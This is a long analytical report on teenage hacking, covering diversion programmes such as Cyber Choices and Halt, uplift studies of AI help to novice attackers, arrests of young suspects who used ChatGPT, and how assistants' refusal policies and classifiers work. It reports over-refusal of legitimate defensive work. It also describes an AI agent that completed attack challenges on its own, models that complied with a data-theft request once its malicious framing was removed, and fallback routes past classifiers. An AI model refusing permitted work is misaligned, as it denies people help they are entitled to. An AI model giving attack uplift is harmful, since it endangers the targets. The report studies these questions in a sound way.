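For crime of any kind, the agency compared the Cyber Choices group with the Ministry of Justice's one-year reoffending rates. The rates were 15.1% for juveniles and 8.5% for adults in the Cyber Choices group, compared with 32.9% and 25.8% in the ministry's figures. Both sets of rates count proven offences, which is an improvement, but the ministry follows people who have already received a caution or a sentence, whereas Cyber Choices also accepts people the police only consider at risk. A 13-year-old who bought one attack from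 a booter would probably have a lower risk of reoffending than the average convicted teenager even if nobody intervened.

The agency followed some people for nearly eight years and others for only about five months. It is right that a longer follow-up gives people more time to reoffend, which counts against the programme when the benchmark covers one year. But a longer follow-up does not correct for a group that started with a lower risk. In the early years, the agency also sometimes assumed, without confirmation, that an intervention had taken place because it had assigned the task to somebody. It acknowledges that the study has no comparison group and does not show a causal effect. Its proposed next steps, a fixed twelve-month follow-up and interviews after any new offence, would improve the data but would not add a comparison group.

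The study is more useful for showing who reoffended. At least 138 of the 144 people who reoffended had no new computer offence on their record. Of the 28 people with an earlier common assault, 57% reoffended, compared with 13% of everyone else. By age, reoffending was highest among those referred at 14 or 15, at 19%, and none of the 56 people aged 25 or over had a new proven offence. The agency suggests keeping lessons and career advice for people who hack out of curiosity, and developing a separate track for those who do it for money.

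### How a mild programme can make things worse

Diversion has a better record in some reviews of ordinary youth crime. The agency cites a 2018 review by Wilson, Brennan and Olaghere for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes reviews of social policy research. They found that police-led diversion reduced reoffending by an average of 13% compared with traditional processing through the justice system. A reduction of that size would lower the ministry's juvenile rate from 32.9% to 28.6%.

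Van Delft, Zeijlmans and colleagues (2025) report in *The effectiveness of the Dutch juvenile diversion program Halt* that other reviews have found no overall effect, and that most studies compare diversion with formal processing. A programme can do better than prosecution and still do worse than leaving the person alone. For most people who ask an assistant about hacking, the realistic alternative to intervention is no action by anyone in authority.

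An experiment in the Netherlands made that comparison. The Halt programme, short for *Het Alternatief* (the alternative), deals with 12-to-17-year-olds who commit minor offences such as vandalism or shoplifting. They do up to 20 hours of community work and learning assignments, apologise to the victim and may have to pay for the damage. In return they avoid a criminal record. In 2003 and 2004, researchers randomly assigned 944 of these offenders either to Halt or to a group that visited a Halt office with their parents, filled in a questionnaire and went home unpunished.

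The original evaluation found no significant difference in overall reoffending. Vooren, Rud and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of a restorative justice programme (Halt) on educational outcomes*, reanalysed the data for the 815 participants they could link to official records. A simple comparison of those who completed Halt with everyone else again found no significant difference. But about a fifth of those assigned to Halt had dropped out. The dropouts were more likely to come from single-parent homes and to have a record of school suspensions, so those who finished were not a random group.

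To deal with this, Vooren and colleagues used the random assignment to estimate the programme's effect. Being assigned to Halt raised reoffending within a year by 5.4 percentage points and the chance of completing the programme by about 81 points. Dividing 5.4 by 0.81 gives an estimated increase in reoffending of 6.7 points for those who completed Halt. The rate among those who did not take part was 17.1%, so this is a relative increase of 39%.

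The estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from almost zero to about 13 points. The method also assumes that being assigned to Halt had no effect on those who dropped out, although they may have completed part of the programme and risked prosecution by leaving. The education results are mixed. Vooren and colleagues found that Halt reduced enrolment in higher education by 9 points, whereas Rud, Van Klaveren and colleagues, in *The Effect of Restorative Juvenile Justice on Early School Leaving*, had found in the same experiment that it kept more young people from leaving school early.

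Still, the Halt study used random assignment, so it is better evidence than any study so far of Cyber Choices or Hack_Right, and it found no sign that Halt helped. Vooren and colleagues suggest that a light punishment may let offenders feel the matter is settled, as a teenager might after cleaning a shop for eight hours. They cite an experiment in Israeli day-care centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a small fine, apparently because they felt they had paid for the extra time. The delay of one or two months before the first meeting may also have weakened the link between the offence and the response. Vooren and colleagues recommend a tougher programme, although their results are also consistent with doing less.

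Halt has changed since then, and it usually handles shoplifters and vandals rather than hackers. Van Delft and colleagues have designed a new trial with 1,300 young people, again with a group that receives no intervention. The trial excludes Hack_Right cases, so it will not settle whether the approach works for computer crime.

Labelling is one of several other explanations criminologists have for why programmes backfire. If officials treat a teenager as an offender, other people may do the same, and the teenager may come to accept the label. This works against the change of identity that helps people stop offending.

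Another problem is net-widening, which means drawing in people who would have stopped offending anyway. Suppose police refer 100 teenagers to a programme, and ten of them would otherwise reoffend. If the programme stops five of the ten but raises the risk for the other 90 by 6 percentage points, it causes about as many new cases as it prevents. Officers would see some teenagers stop offending and might reasonably believe the programme was working.

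Van 't Zand and colleagues note that a warning visit from the police may also raise a hacker's standing or add to the thrill, and that some people may respond by hiding their activities better. There is little evidence that this happens. None of the respondents in the Cambridge survey reported offending more afterwards, but one thought the police had come because "they were interested in my Cyber Skills".

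The Dutch police have tried to avoid labelling in a one-day event for people aged 12 to 25 who like computing and tend to test limits online. They advertise it as an event about talent and don't mention offending. Andriessen, van Leuken and van 't Hoff-de Goede (2024), in *Jong ICT-talent op het rechte pad houden* (keeping young computing talent on the right path), studied three of these events. They withheld the event's name from their evaluation so that participants who searched for it would not easily discover the police's purpose. They warned that bringing these young people together might teach some of them the wrong things, and that most of the speakers had no training in managing such groups. Police involvement might also put off those already breaking rules, whom the event most needs to reach.

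### What an assistant could supply

Nobody has tested whether an AI assistant can do any part of what these programmes do, so applying their results to assistants is an inference. The easiest part for an assistant to take on is giving information. It can tell a 15-year-old that paying a booter to attack a friend is a crime, describe how an attack affects people, and suggest lawful places to practise. It can do this when the teenager asks, whereas the police often arrive much later. One recipient of a British warning complained that the police had turned up "years after" the activity stopped.

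An ordinary conversation with an assistant also involves no police letter or official referral, so it probably carries less risk of labelling, but the assistant's wording could still do some harm. A pupil who asks how to check the school's website for weaknesses and gets a lecture about prison may feel accused, with no officer there to hear their explanation. The assistant could instead ask whether the school has agreed to the check and explain why that matters.

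It is less clear whether an assistant can provide the kind of discussion workshop participants seemed to value. An assistant can ask what someone is trying to do and help them think about who might get hurt, but a teenager may take the same advice more seriously from a professional who once received a police warning. An assistant usually cannot bring a parent into the conversation, and it can suggest an apprenticeship but not offer one.

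Other parts of these programmes require legal authority. The police can show someone that they are not anonymous by visiting their home, and a prosecutor can offer to drop a case if the person completes a course. Officials can also check for earlier offences, which would help them distinguish a curious beginner from someone with a history of violence or fraud. An assistant that threatened a police visit would usually be bluffing, and a beginner who realised this might stop trusting its legal advice too.

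Assistants also deal with a much wider group of people than Hack_Right, which admits offenders who have confessed and want to take part. Many beginners who ask an assistant about hacking have done nothing wrong. Most need no diversion, and a reply designed for the few who do could discourage or offend the rest.

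## What an assistant's answer adds to a beginner's ability

A beginner who gets an answer from an assistant might have found the same thing in a textbook or a video. Researchers therefore treat uplift as the difference between how people perform a task with access to an AI system and how they would have performed without it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes studies that measure this difference. Most of these studies randomly assign people to work with or without the AI, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

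Suppose 20 of 100 beginners can complete a security exercise with search engines, tutorials and ready-made tools, and 35 of 100 can when they also have an assistant. The assistant's uplift is the difference, 15 percentage points. All 35 may feel that the assistant helped, but about 20 of them would have succeeded without it.

Deciding whether an assistant should refuse requires a narrower comparison, between its help and the help people could get from other AI models. Someone it refuses can try another assistant, or download a free model and run it on their own computer, where no company screens the requests. If 33 of the 100 could complete the exercise with a downloaded model, a refusal would stop only two people. Trials usually compare AI with no AI, so their results are closer to the most that one company's refusals could prevent than to what those refusals would prevent in practice.

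### Understanding, tools and action

An assistant can explain how something works or write a program that does it. It can also act as an agent, which means that it runs programs and responds to the results by itself. These kinds of help leave the beginner with different amounts still to do:

| What the assistant supplies | Where else a beginner might get it | What the beginner still has to do |
|---|---|---|
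| Understanding | Textbooks, videos, forums | Find or write a program, get it working and use it |
| A working tool | Ready-made programs, if one suits the purpose | Run it and deal with whatever goes wrong |
| Action by an agent | A booter or a skilled accomplice | Set the goal and occasionally restart the agent |

For someone without skill, going from understanding an attack to having a working tool is the step that matters most. A 15-year-old who has read a good explanation of denial-of-service attacks still cannot carry one out unless they can write a program or find one. A finished program gives them an ability they did not have, while it saves some time for an experienced programmer, who could have written it unaided.

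Ready-made tools reduce this difference. A booter already sells what request B asks for, so an assistant would add more where no ready-made tool exists. Security professionals call attackers who depend on other people's programs "script kiddies". Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, point out that these attackers used to need a more skilled programmer to prepare the code, even when a weakness was publicly known, but an agent can now write and run it on demand.

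The help that adds most to an attack may also teach a learner the least. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) cites a study in which programmers who used AI for tasks with an unfamiliar software library learned less about it and finished only slightly sooner. If that holds for security, an assistant could often explain a weakness and withhold the finished program without the learner losing much. The learner would still lose something, because many people learn to program by altering code that already works.

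### Beginners with a chatbot

Few researchers have run controlled studies of this question. In mid-2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies. Six of the studies were about biology, and only some of the others were about security. The teams did not expect to publish three of them because of security concerns or commercial secrecy. The median study had 110 participants.

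The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned one of the few trials in which beginners attempted attacks. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026 (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Only half had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges formed three chains, each building up in several steps to a complete attack on a practice system.

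AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for beginners and by 5 points for participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant.

Suppose there were 40 beginners in each group, and 12 finished without AI while 19 finished with it. The uplift would be about 18 points, which is large if real, but the margin of error would be about 21 points either way. The true uplift could therefore be anything from slightly below zero to almost 40 points. This result would be weak evidence that AI helps beginners, and no better evidence that it doesn't.

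Among participants who finished a challenge, beginners were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were also not significant, and they cover only the people who finished, who may have differed between the two groups.

AI helped beginners most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seemed to give people some basic skills and a reason to carry on rather than a boost at every step. This makes refusals hard to design, because the first questions in an attack exercise probably resemble the ones a curious learner asks. An assistant that blocked them would turn away many learners to slow down a few attackers.

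The trial also measured the models with their safeguards in place. Half of the participants with AI had at least one query refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues report that the refusals made participants less efficient, so the models might have provided more uplift without them.

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant to 41 of the 95 contestants in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest on a university campus. The chat records show how beginners used the assistant, but the study had no comparison group of beginners without AI, so it could not measure how much the assistant added to their ability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) makes that comparison in biology, and also compares beginners with AI to experts and to the models working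 alone.

Among contestants who knew little about security, 15% of those who also knew little about AI solved more than one of the 17 challenges, compared with 91% of those who had a lot of experience with AI. Tang and colleagues suggest that skill with AI partly made up for missing knowledge. However, they measured experience with AI by asking how many security challenges people had solved with it, so the group with more AI experience also had more practice at security.

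Contestants most often pasted in a whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. Some of the weakest contestants did this repeatedly with the same challenge and succeeded 13% of the time, about half the usual rate for beginners. One of the 12 contestants with no experience instead kept asking for explanations and used what they learned in the next request. This person solved several challenges and came second in that group. They said afterwards that their biggest problem had been not knowing what to ask.

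Results from another contest suggest that AI agents can widen the gap between beginners and experts. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained a good deal from the agents, while less skilled teams did worse. The teams were not randomly assigned, so those with agents may have differed in other ways.

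This seems to conflict with the larger gain for beginners on the easiest chain in the British trial. Task difficulty may explain the difference. Experts gain little from help with a task they can already do, while on a very hard task a beginner may not be able to tell good advice from bad.

Schachner and Wachter followed one beginner for almost a year. She was one of the two researchers, a computer science student with about six years of IT work experience but none in hacking. With an AI agent, she solved four of five challenges from an Austrian competition. One took her seven hours, while the competitors who answered a survey averaged 1.8 hours, and she gave up on another after ten hours and 20 attempts. Afterwards, she felt that she could do beginner-level tasks alone and that hacking was no longer only for an elite. A beginner without her IT background might have gained much less.

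AI can also help beginners defend systems. Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, asked 34 people to spot phishing emails, which trick readers into giving away sensitive information, and 24 people to spot signs of an intrusion. With AI, participants raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. If an assistant refused every question about attacks, beginners would lose some of this benefit, because they need to know what an intrusion looks like to spot one.

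### When an agent does the work

In the spring of 2026 Sperisen and colleagues reused the challenges that had defeated most people in the British trial, this time giving them to Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, running on models that were then publicly available. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only to deal with programs that had stopped responding. They concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now complete such tasks.

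No beginners took part in this second study. The people supervising the agent knew the challenges had solutions and could presumably tell when it was stuck, whereas a beginner might have given up during installation. The comparison is still informative because people with chatbots had spent up to eight hours on the same challenges and mostly failed.

Newer models account for part of the improvement, but the university contest suggests that working as an agent also helps. Tang and colleagues ran agents on the same models that contestants could use through the chat assistant. The best agent scored enough points for second place after running for about four hours, for less than $100. The models could evidently solve many of the challenges, but contestants often failed to get solutions from them because they gave too little context or pursued a wrong idea.

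A beginner who wants to cause harm with an agent therefore mostly needs a goal and some patience. With a chatbot, they would also have to ask sensible follow-up questions, get code to run and interpret errors, and many people fail at one of these.

Exercises make agents look more capable than they would be against a well-run organisation, because nobody was watching the practice systems for intruders. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include active defenders. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that people who tried Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable security models in real settings found that the models might still need considerable human expertise to work well. But a beginner could choose an easier target than a well-run organisation. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled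 people can already break into many systems whose owners have not installed security updates, or will be able to very soon.

Studies of uplift also go out of date quickly. AISI, the institute that commissioned the British trial, reports that the best models of 2024 could barely complete beginner-level security tasks. In its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of security task models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Newer models have since exceeded that projection. When Aguirre and colleagues published their trial in May 2026, the models it used were no longer the best available.

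Paskov and colleagues note that people now use AI throughout their ordinary work, which makes it hard to keep a control group from using it. It is also unclear whether "without AI" is still the right comparison for a teenager who has several assistants on their phone.

### Arrests in Japan and South Korea

In most of the cases below, the young person suspected of committing a computer crime with ChatGPT already had some skill, so these reports don't settle whether assistants give beginners dangerous abilities.

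Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 in early 2025 on suspicion of using other people's login details to take out phone lines with Rakuten Mobile and reselling the lines for cryptocurrency worth 7.5 million yen, or about $50,000. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the boys had admitted the allegations, that the 16-year-old had led the programming, and that they had bought the login details from someone they met on Telegram. The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) reports that they bought more than three billion IDs and passwords.

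Accounts of ChatGPT's part in the scheme differ. VnExpress' *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025), an AFP story, reports that the boys used it to develop the program. Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT* reports that they used it to improve the speed and efficiency of a home-made program. Either way, the scheme also depended on stolen login details, which came from a person rather than an assistant.

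In the second Japanese case, police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka in December 2025 over an attack on the operator of the Kaikatsu Club internet cafés. According to Adnkronos' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), a Jiji Press report, police say he took about 7.25 million sets of membership details with a program he had created using ChatGPT. He admitted the charges and said it was fun to find weaknesses in systems. The comment suggests he had some practice at finding them, but it does not show whether he could have written the program without help.

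In July 2026 Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old over the cancellation of 46,812 accounts at Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, the previous November. Police say he used ChatGPT to develop a malicious program, according to The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service*. *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (Adnkronos/Jiji Press, 2026) adds that he had started programming at around the fourth grade of elementary school and had found the weakness himself. Without those details, the police account could describe a beginner who asked for an attack and received one.

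Hiru News, a Sri Lankan outlet, quotes the boy as saying that he wrote the code for the cancellations himself, but it was slow, so he asked ChatGPT for help and finished it in another programming language. If this is accurate, he already had a working tool and ChatGPT helped him speed it up, which may have increased the damage but did not give him the ability to attack. He has reportedly admitted what he did, so the main uncertainty is how much of the program came from ChatGPT. Police had already arrested him in June on suspicion of other computer crimes.

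In the much larger South Korean case, police allege that seven people stole 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations and demanded a total of 360 million won, about $270,000, from 38 of them (The Korea Times, *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses*, 2026). The alleged ringleader is a 32-year-old who did not study computing. 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (has the era of "AI hacking for everyone" arrived?), presents the case as showing that anyone can hack with AI. A few weeks earlier, after a separate series of bank intrusions, President Lee Jae Myung said that AI made hacking easy "even without specialized skills" (Smalley, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, 2026).

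The suspect is a poor example of this because he was not a beginner. 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (South Korea's first AI-assisted hacking case), reports that he studied arts and sports and said he had taught himself hacking from YouTube and blogs. But he also worked for a security company from 2019 to 2022, carrying out simulated attacks.

The case is better evidence about speed. At the end of August 2026, according to police, he began using an AI coding agent and Artex, a system that performs penetration tests by itself, and then broke into 60 organisations in 44 days. That leaves about 30 for the previous year, so the monthly rate rose roughly sixteenfold. Other things may also have changed, such as the number of accomplices or the choice of easier targets, and investigators may have found the recent intrusions easier to trace. All of these figures come from the police, who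 in late October had passed the main suspect's case to prosecutors and were still questioning the others.

### Who is missing from the arrests

Even if a suspect really was a beginner, his arrest could not show that the AI made him more capable, because nobody knows what he would have done without it. Police and reporters also have some reason to emphasise ChatGPT, since its involvement makes a familiar kind of crime newsworthy, and a suspect may find it convenient to blame it in part.

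The larger problem with news reports of arrests, as with studies of gaming that begin with offenders, is that they omit the people who did no harm. Suppose an assistant helps 10,000 beginners write a program that tests passwords. Most try it on their own accounts or on a practice machine, but two attack a company and are arrested. News reports would cover only those two, and would look the same if the assistant had helped only 50 people, although the risk attached to each answer would then be 200 times higher. The reports also omit would-be attackers who gave up after a refusal, so they can hide the good that refusals do.

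AI companies see more of how people misuse their models than the police do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used its model Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malicious software. Each account received a risk score that combined the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. A person's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

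This suggests that people with little skill can obtain seriously worrying help. The scores do not measure uplift, because they do not compare what these people did with what they could have done using other tools. The accounts are also a selected group, because Guru and colleagues chose banned users whose activity they could describe in detail. Anthropic could in principle compare these users with others who asked similar questions and showed no sign of wrongdoing, though it mostly has no record of what those others did after the conversation ended.

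## How assistants decide what to refuse, and where they err

An assistant cannot measure how much its answer would add to a particular person's abilities, so AI companies decide in advance which kinds of request their models should decline. They implement those decisions in several layers, each of which produces its own errors.

### Policy, training and classifiers

The first layer is a written policy. According to *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a company usually writes down what its model may help with, gathers or generates examples that follow those rules, and then trains the model on them. Training produces a tendency rather than a fixed rule, so a model may answer one request and decline another that is almost the same.

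Some models also have classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests or replies and can block them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes two stages of screening. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags any conversation that seems to concern security. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the reply.

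When the classifier blocks a question on most of Anthropic's interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead. Anthropic says this model has its own safety systems, so it may also decline. But a beginner whose question about denial-of-service attacks triggers the classifier could still get a good explanation from the older model.

Anthropic releases the same underlying model in two forms: Fable, for the general public, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and Anthropic reported similarly low rates for another recent model, Opus 5. Those tests covered all subjects, not just security. Fable 5.1, which has stricter classifiers, blocks some harmless security work. Most of Claude's over-refusal in security therefore probably now comes from the classifiers rather than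 from training.

### Anthropic's four categories

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published the categories that it trains Fable 5's security classifiers to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Denial of service, malicious software, hiding an attack from security tools | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, getting past a login, turning a weakness into a working attack | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
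| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding weaknesses that other tools already find | Allow many requests but still block a large share |
| Benign use | Education, secure coding, general descriptions of attacks, well-known past weaknesses | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic prohibits the activities in the first row because they help attackers far more than defenders, although it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them. High-risk activities are part of a security professional's ordinary work. Anthropic says the lawful cases differ from the harmful ones in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The classifiers cannot determine either, so they block the whole category.

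They also block some requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless. The company calls this the "safety margin", and only requests that look very clearly safe avoid it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, expecting this to frustrate users.

The rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless ones a wider safety margin blocks for each additional harmful request it stops. Imagine 10,000 security requests, 50 of them harmful. A classifier with a narrow margin might catch 45 of the 50 and wrongly block 2% of the rest, or 199 requests. With a wider margin, it might catch 49 and wrongly block 8%, or 796. The wider margin would then stop four more harmful requests but block 597 more harmless ones. That could be justified if the four requests would have led to attacks that disabled hospitals, but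 might not be if they would only have interrupted games.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said its safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers every restricted subject and includes many people who never mention security. Someone who asks about hacking every day would presumably have triggered the safeguards much more often.

Anthropic has since loosened the rules a little. Fable 5.1, released in September, looks for weaknesses in source code for any user. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that outsiders usually have, because attackers do this more often than defenders. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable at security, but its updated safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures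 and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer security interventions per session. Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and the writing of exploits (programs that take advantage of a weakness), but made about 60% fewer security blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests.

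If both reductions applied to the same people, only about 16 of every 100 original blocks would remain, but Anthropic may have measured them on different groups. Anthropic also says the safeguards on 5.2 are as strong as those on 5.1. If that is true, and if people made similar requests of both, more than half of the security blocks on 5.1 were unnecessary.

### Where the five requests fall

A question about how a denial-of-service attack works is benign, a category that also covers education, general descriptions of attacks, and anything taught in schools or explained on Wikipedia. A request for a program that knocks a friend's console offline is prohibited. Both concern the same attack, so the classifier has to distinguish requests for an explanation from requests for a tool.

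Request C, how to check the school's website for weaknesses, could fall into either of the middle categories. Scanning a public site for common weaknesses is low-risk, but trying to get past a login or prove that a weakness is real is high-risk. Written permission from the school would make such a test lawful, but Fable's classifiers are designed to block it anyway.

Request D, how to practise on a machine built to be attacked, divides in a similar way. Suggesting practice sites is education, but solving an exercise on one of them means breaking into a machine, which looks like high-risk hacking even though the machine was built for it. Anthropic's list puts bug bounties in the high-risk category but does not mention capture-the-flag exercises. A teenager who takes the National Crime Agency's advice to try a bug bounty may therefore find that Anthropic's best public model will not help with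 the work, though the older model that takes over might.

The security classifiers don't cover Request E, which asks for help with a game cheat. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the subjects these leave out and that it does not consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which applies to cheats. Criminologists often describe cheating at games as an early step towards computer crime, but they are interested in where a person may be heading, and the classifiers' categories concern the damage an answer could do. A block on cheats would mostly affect people who would never become serious offenders, since very few people who cheat at games do.

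### Judging what a request contains

Linder and colleagues think rules based on broad topics restrict defenders too much and give inconsistent results. In February 2026 they proposed scoring each request on five scales instead. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the research.

To develop the scales, security experts wrote requests that ranged from harmless to malicious and rated them while ignoring any stated purpose. They then looked for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, and revised the scales whenever they found one.

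Linder and colleagues did not rate requests B and C, but their definitions suggest scores like these. The scores for request C assume an answer that explains how to look for common weaknesses but not how to exploit them.

| Scale | What it measures | Request B | Request C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful; near-full if an agent also runs the program | Minimal |
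| Offensive risk | The harm to expect if the person means harm | Low | Low to medium |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the answer contains | Apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience) | Apprentice |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve someone's security | Negligible | Moderate |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Extremely rare | Quite common |

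Request B is the clearest crime of the five, but its risk score is low because a console that drops out of a game soon recovers. A policy based only on the size of the harm might allow it. The other scales give the reasons to refuse, since the program would do most of the work of an attack, protect nobody and have almost no honest users.

Whether an assistant should answer Request C depends on where a company sets its limits. Linder and colleagues give three example policies without recommending any of them. Two would allow a request with minimal contribution, low risk, apprentice-level complexity and moderate benefit, even if legitimate users seldom made it, but the strictest would refuse it. Someone could also argue that the risk is medium because schools hold records about children. A medium score would strengthen the case for refusing.

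The scales leave out users' stated purposes because an attacker can claim any purpose. Linder and colleagues illustrate the problem with a request to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, copy them, and then erase the logs. Three leading models refused the request when it had an openly malicious introduction and complied when it didn't, although the requested actions were identical.

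The example supports their criticism of the models that complied, but it is less convincing as a reason to ignore intent altogether. Attackers have good reason to fake an innocent purpose, but hardly anybody has reason to fake a guilty one, so an admission is much stronger evidence of intent than an excuse. This matters particularly with beginners, who may not know that what they want is illegal and so see no need to hide it. A few words in Request B reveal its purpose. Ignoring intent also means ignoring authorisation, which mostly determines whether hacking is legal.

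The experts also disagreed about how much skill some requests involved, and Linder and colleagues call the frequency scale highly subjective. They acknowledge that the framework evaluates each message separately, so it would miss a conversation that moved from general questions towards a particular target.

Two additions that they leave for later would be especially useful for beginners. One would measure the gap between what the user can already do and what the answer provides. This is close to uplift, though a single message seldom reveals a person's skill. The other would separate giving advice from taking action. A written guide and an agent that follows it can now get the same score, even though the agent leaves a beginner with much less to do.

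### Judging everyone who might send it

Anthropic trains Claude to act in line with a document it calls a constitution. The version published in January 2026 recommends that Claude imagine all the people who might plausibly send an ambiguous message, and choose the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them.

This suits an assistant that usually cannot tell the senders apart. If 995 of every 1,000 people who send request C are curious or look after a website, and the other five have a grudge, a full answer does more harm than good only if the extra harm done by each person with a grudge is more than about 200 times the benefit to each of the others. A list of common weaknesses is unlikely to cause that much harm. Detailed help with breaking into a live school system might, since one intrusion could expose hundreds of pupils' records. The best policy could then be to explain the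 common weaknesses, ask whether the school has agreed to a test, and withhold the detailed help.

Wording matters more under this approach than under Irregular's. A network engineer might want to know how much traffic a console can handle, but would not normally ask for a program to knock a friend's console offline. Most people who phrase the request that way probably intend to do it. Under Irregular's scales, mentioning the friend matters only to the extent that it changes what the program does or how often honest users ask for it.

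The weakness of the constitution's approach is that somebody has to estimate who is asking. The figures of 995 and five are invented, and the true numbers are unknown outside the companies. Linder and colleagues' frequency scale provides half of the estimate because it covers only legitimate users. They suggest adding a scale for other users, since the ratio between the two groups may matter more than either number. Anthropic is better placed than outsiders to estimate that ratio because it already samples real security conversations to test its classifiers.

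Even when Claude makes a sensible judgement about who is probably asking, the user may not receive its answer. The constitution shapes the model's behaviour, but separate classifiers can block its reply.

### How often assistants refuse legitimate work

The largest of these studies of over-refusal in security is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. The researchers collected 2,390 requests from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an authorised contest in which American students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall: 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3.

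| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without it | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |

Campbell and colleagues' count of refusals included flat "no" replies, replies that sent the student to a professional, and replies that stayed general and avoided usable detail. Many people would call the second kind redirection and the third a partial answer. If any replies were of those two kinds, the rate of outright refusal was lower than 12.2%.

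Attack vocabulary makes refusal much more likely, but it explains few of the refusals. Judging from the percentages, only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained such vocabulary, and these accounted for about 36 of the 291 refusals. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from the text, attack words and claims of authorisation together did only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning did much better. The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests rather than to specific words.

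Some defensive tasks resemble attacks more than others. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs. Students who used attack vocabulary and those who didn't were therefore not always asking for the same kind of help, which may explain part of the gap between 30.5% and 11.2%.

More surprisingly, the models refused requests more often when the user claimed to have authorisation. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such a claim may draw attention to how sensitive a request is, or that the models had learned to associate it with people trying to trick them. When they removed the claim from the same requests, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Because the task stayed the same, this is better evidence than comparing different requests, though it amounts to about 11 fewer refusals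 among roughly 130 requests. The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, appears to rest on only about ten requests.

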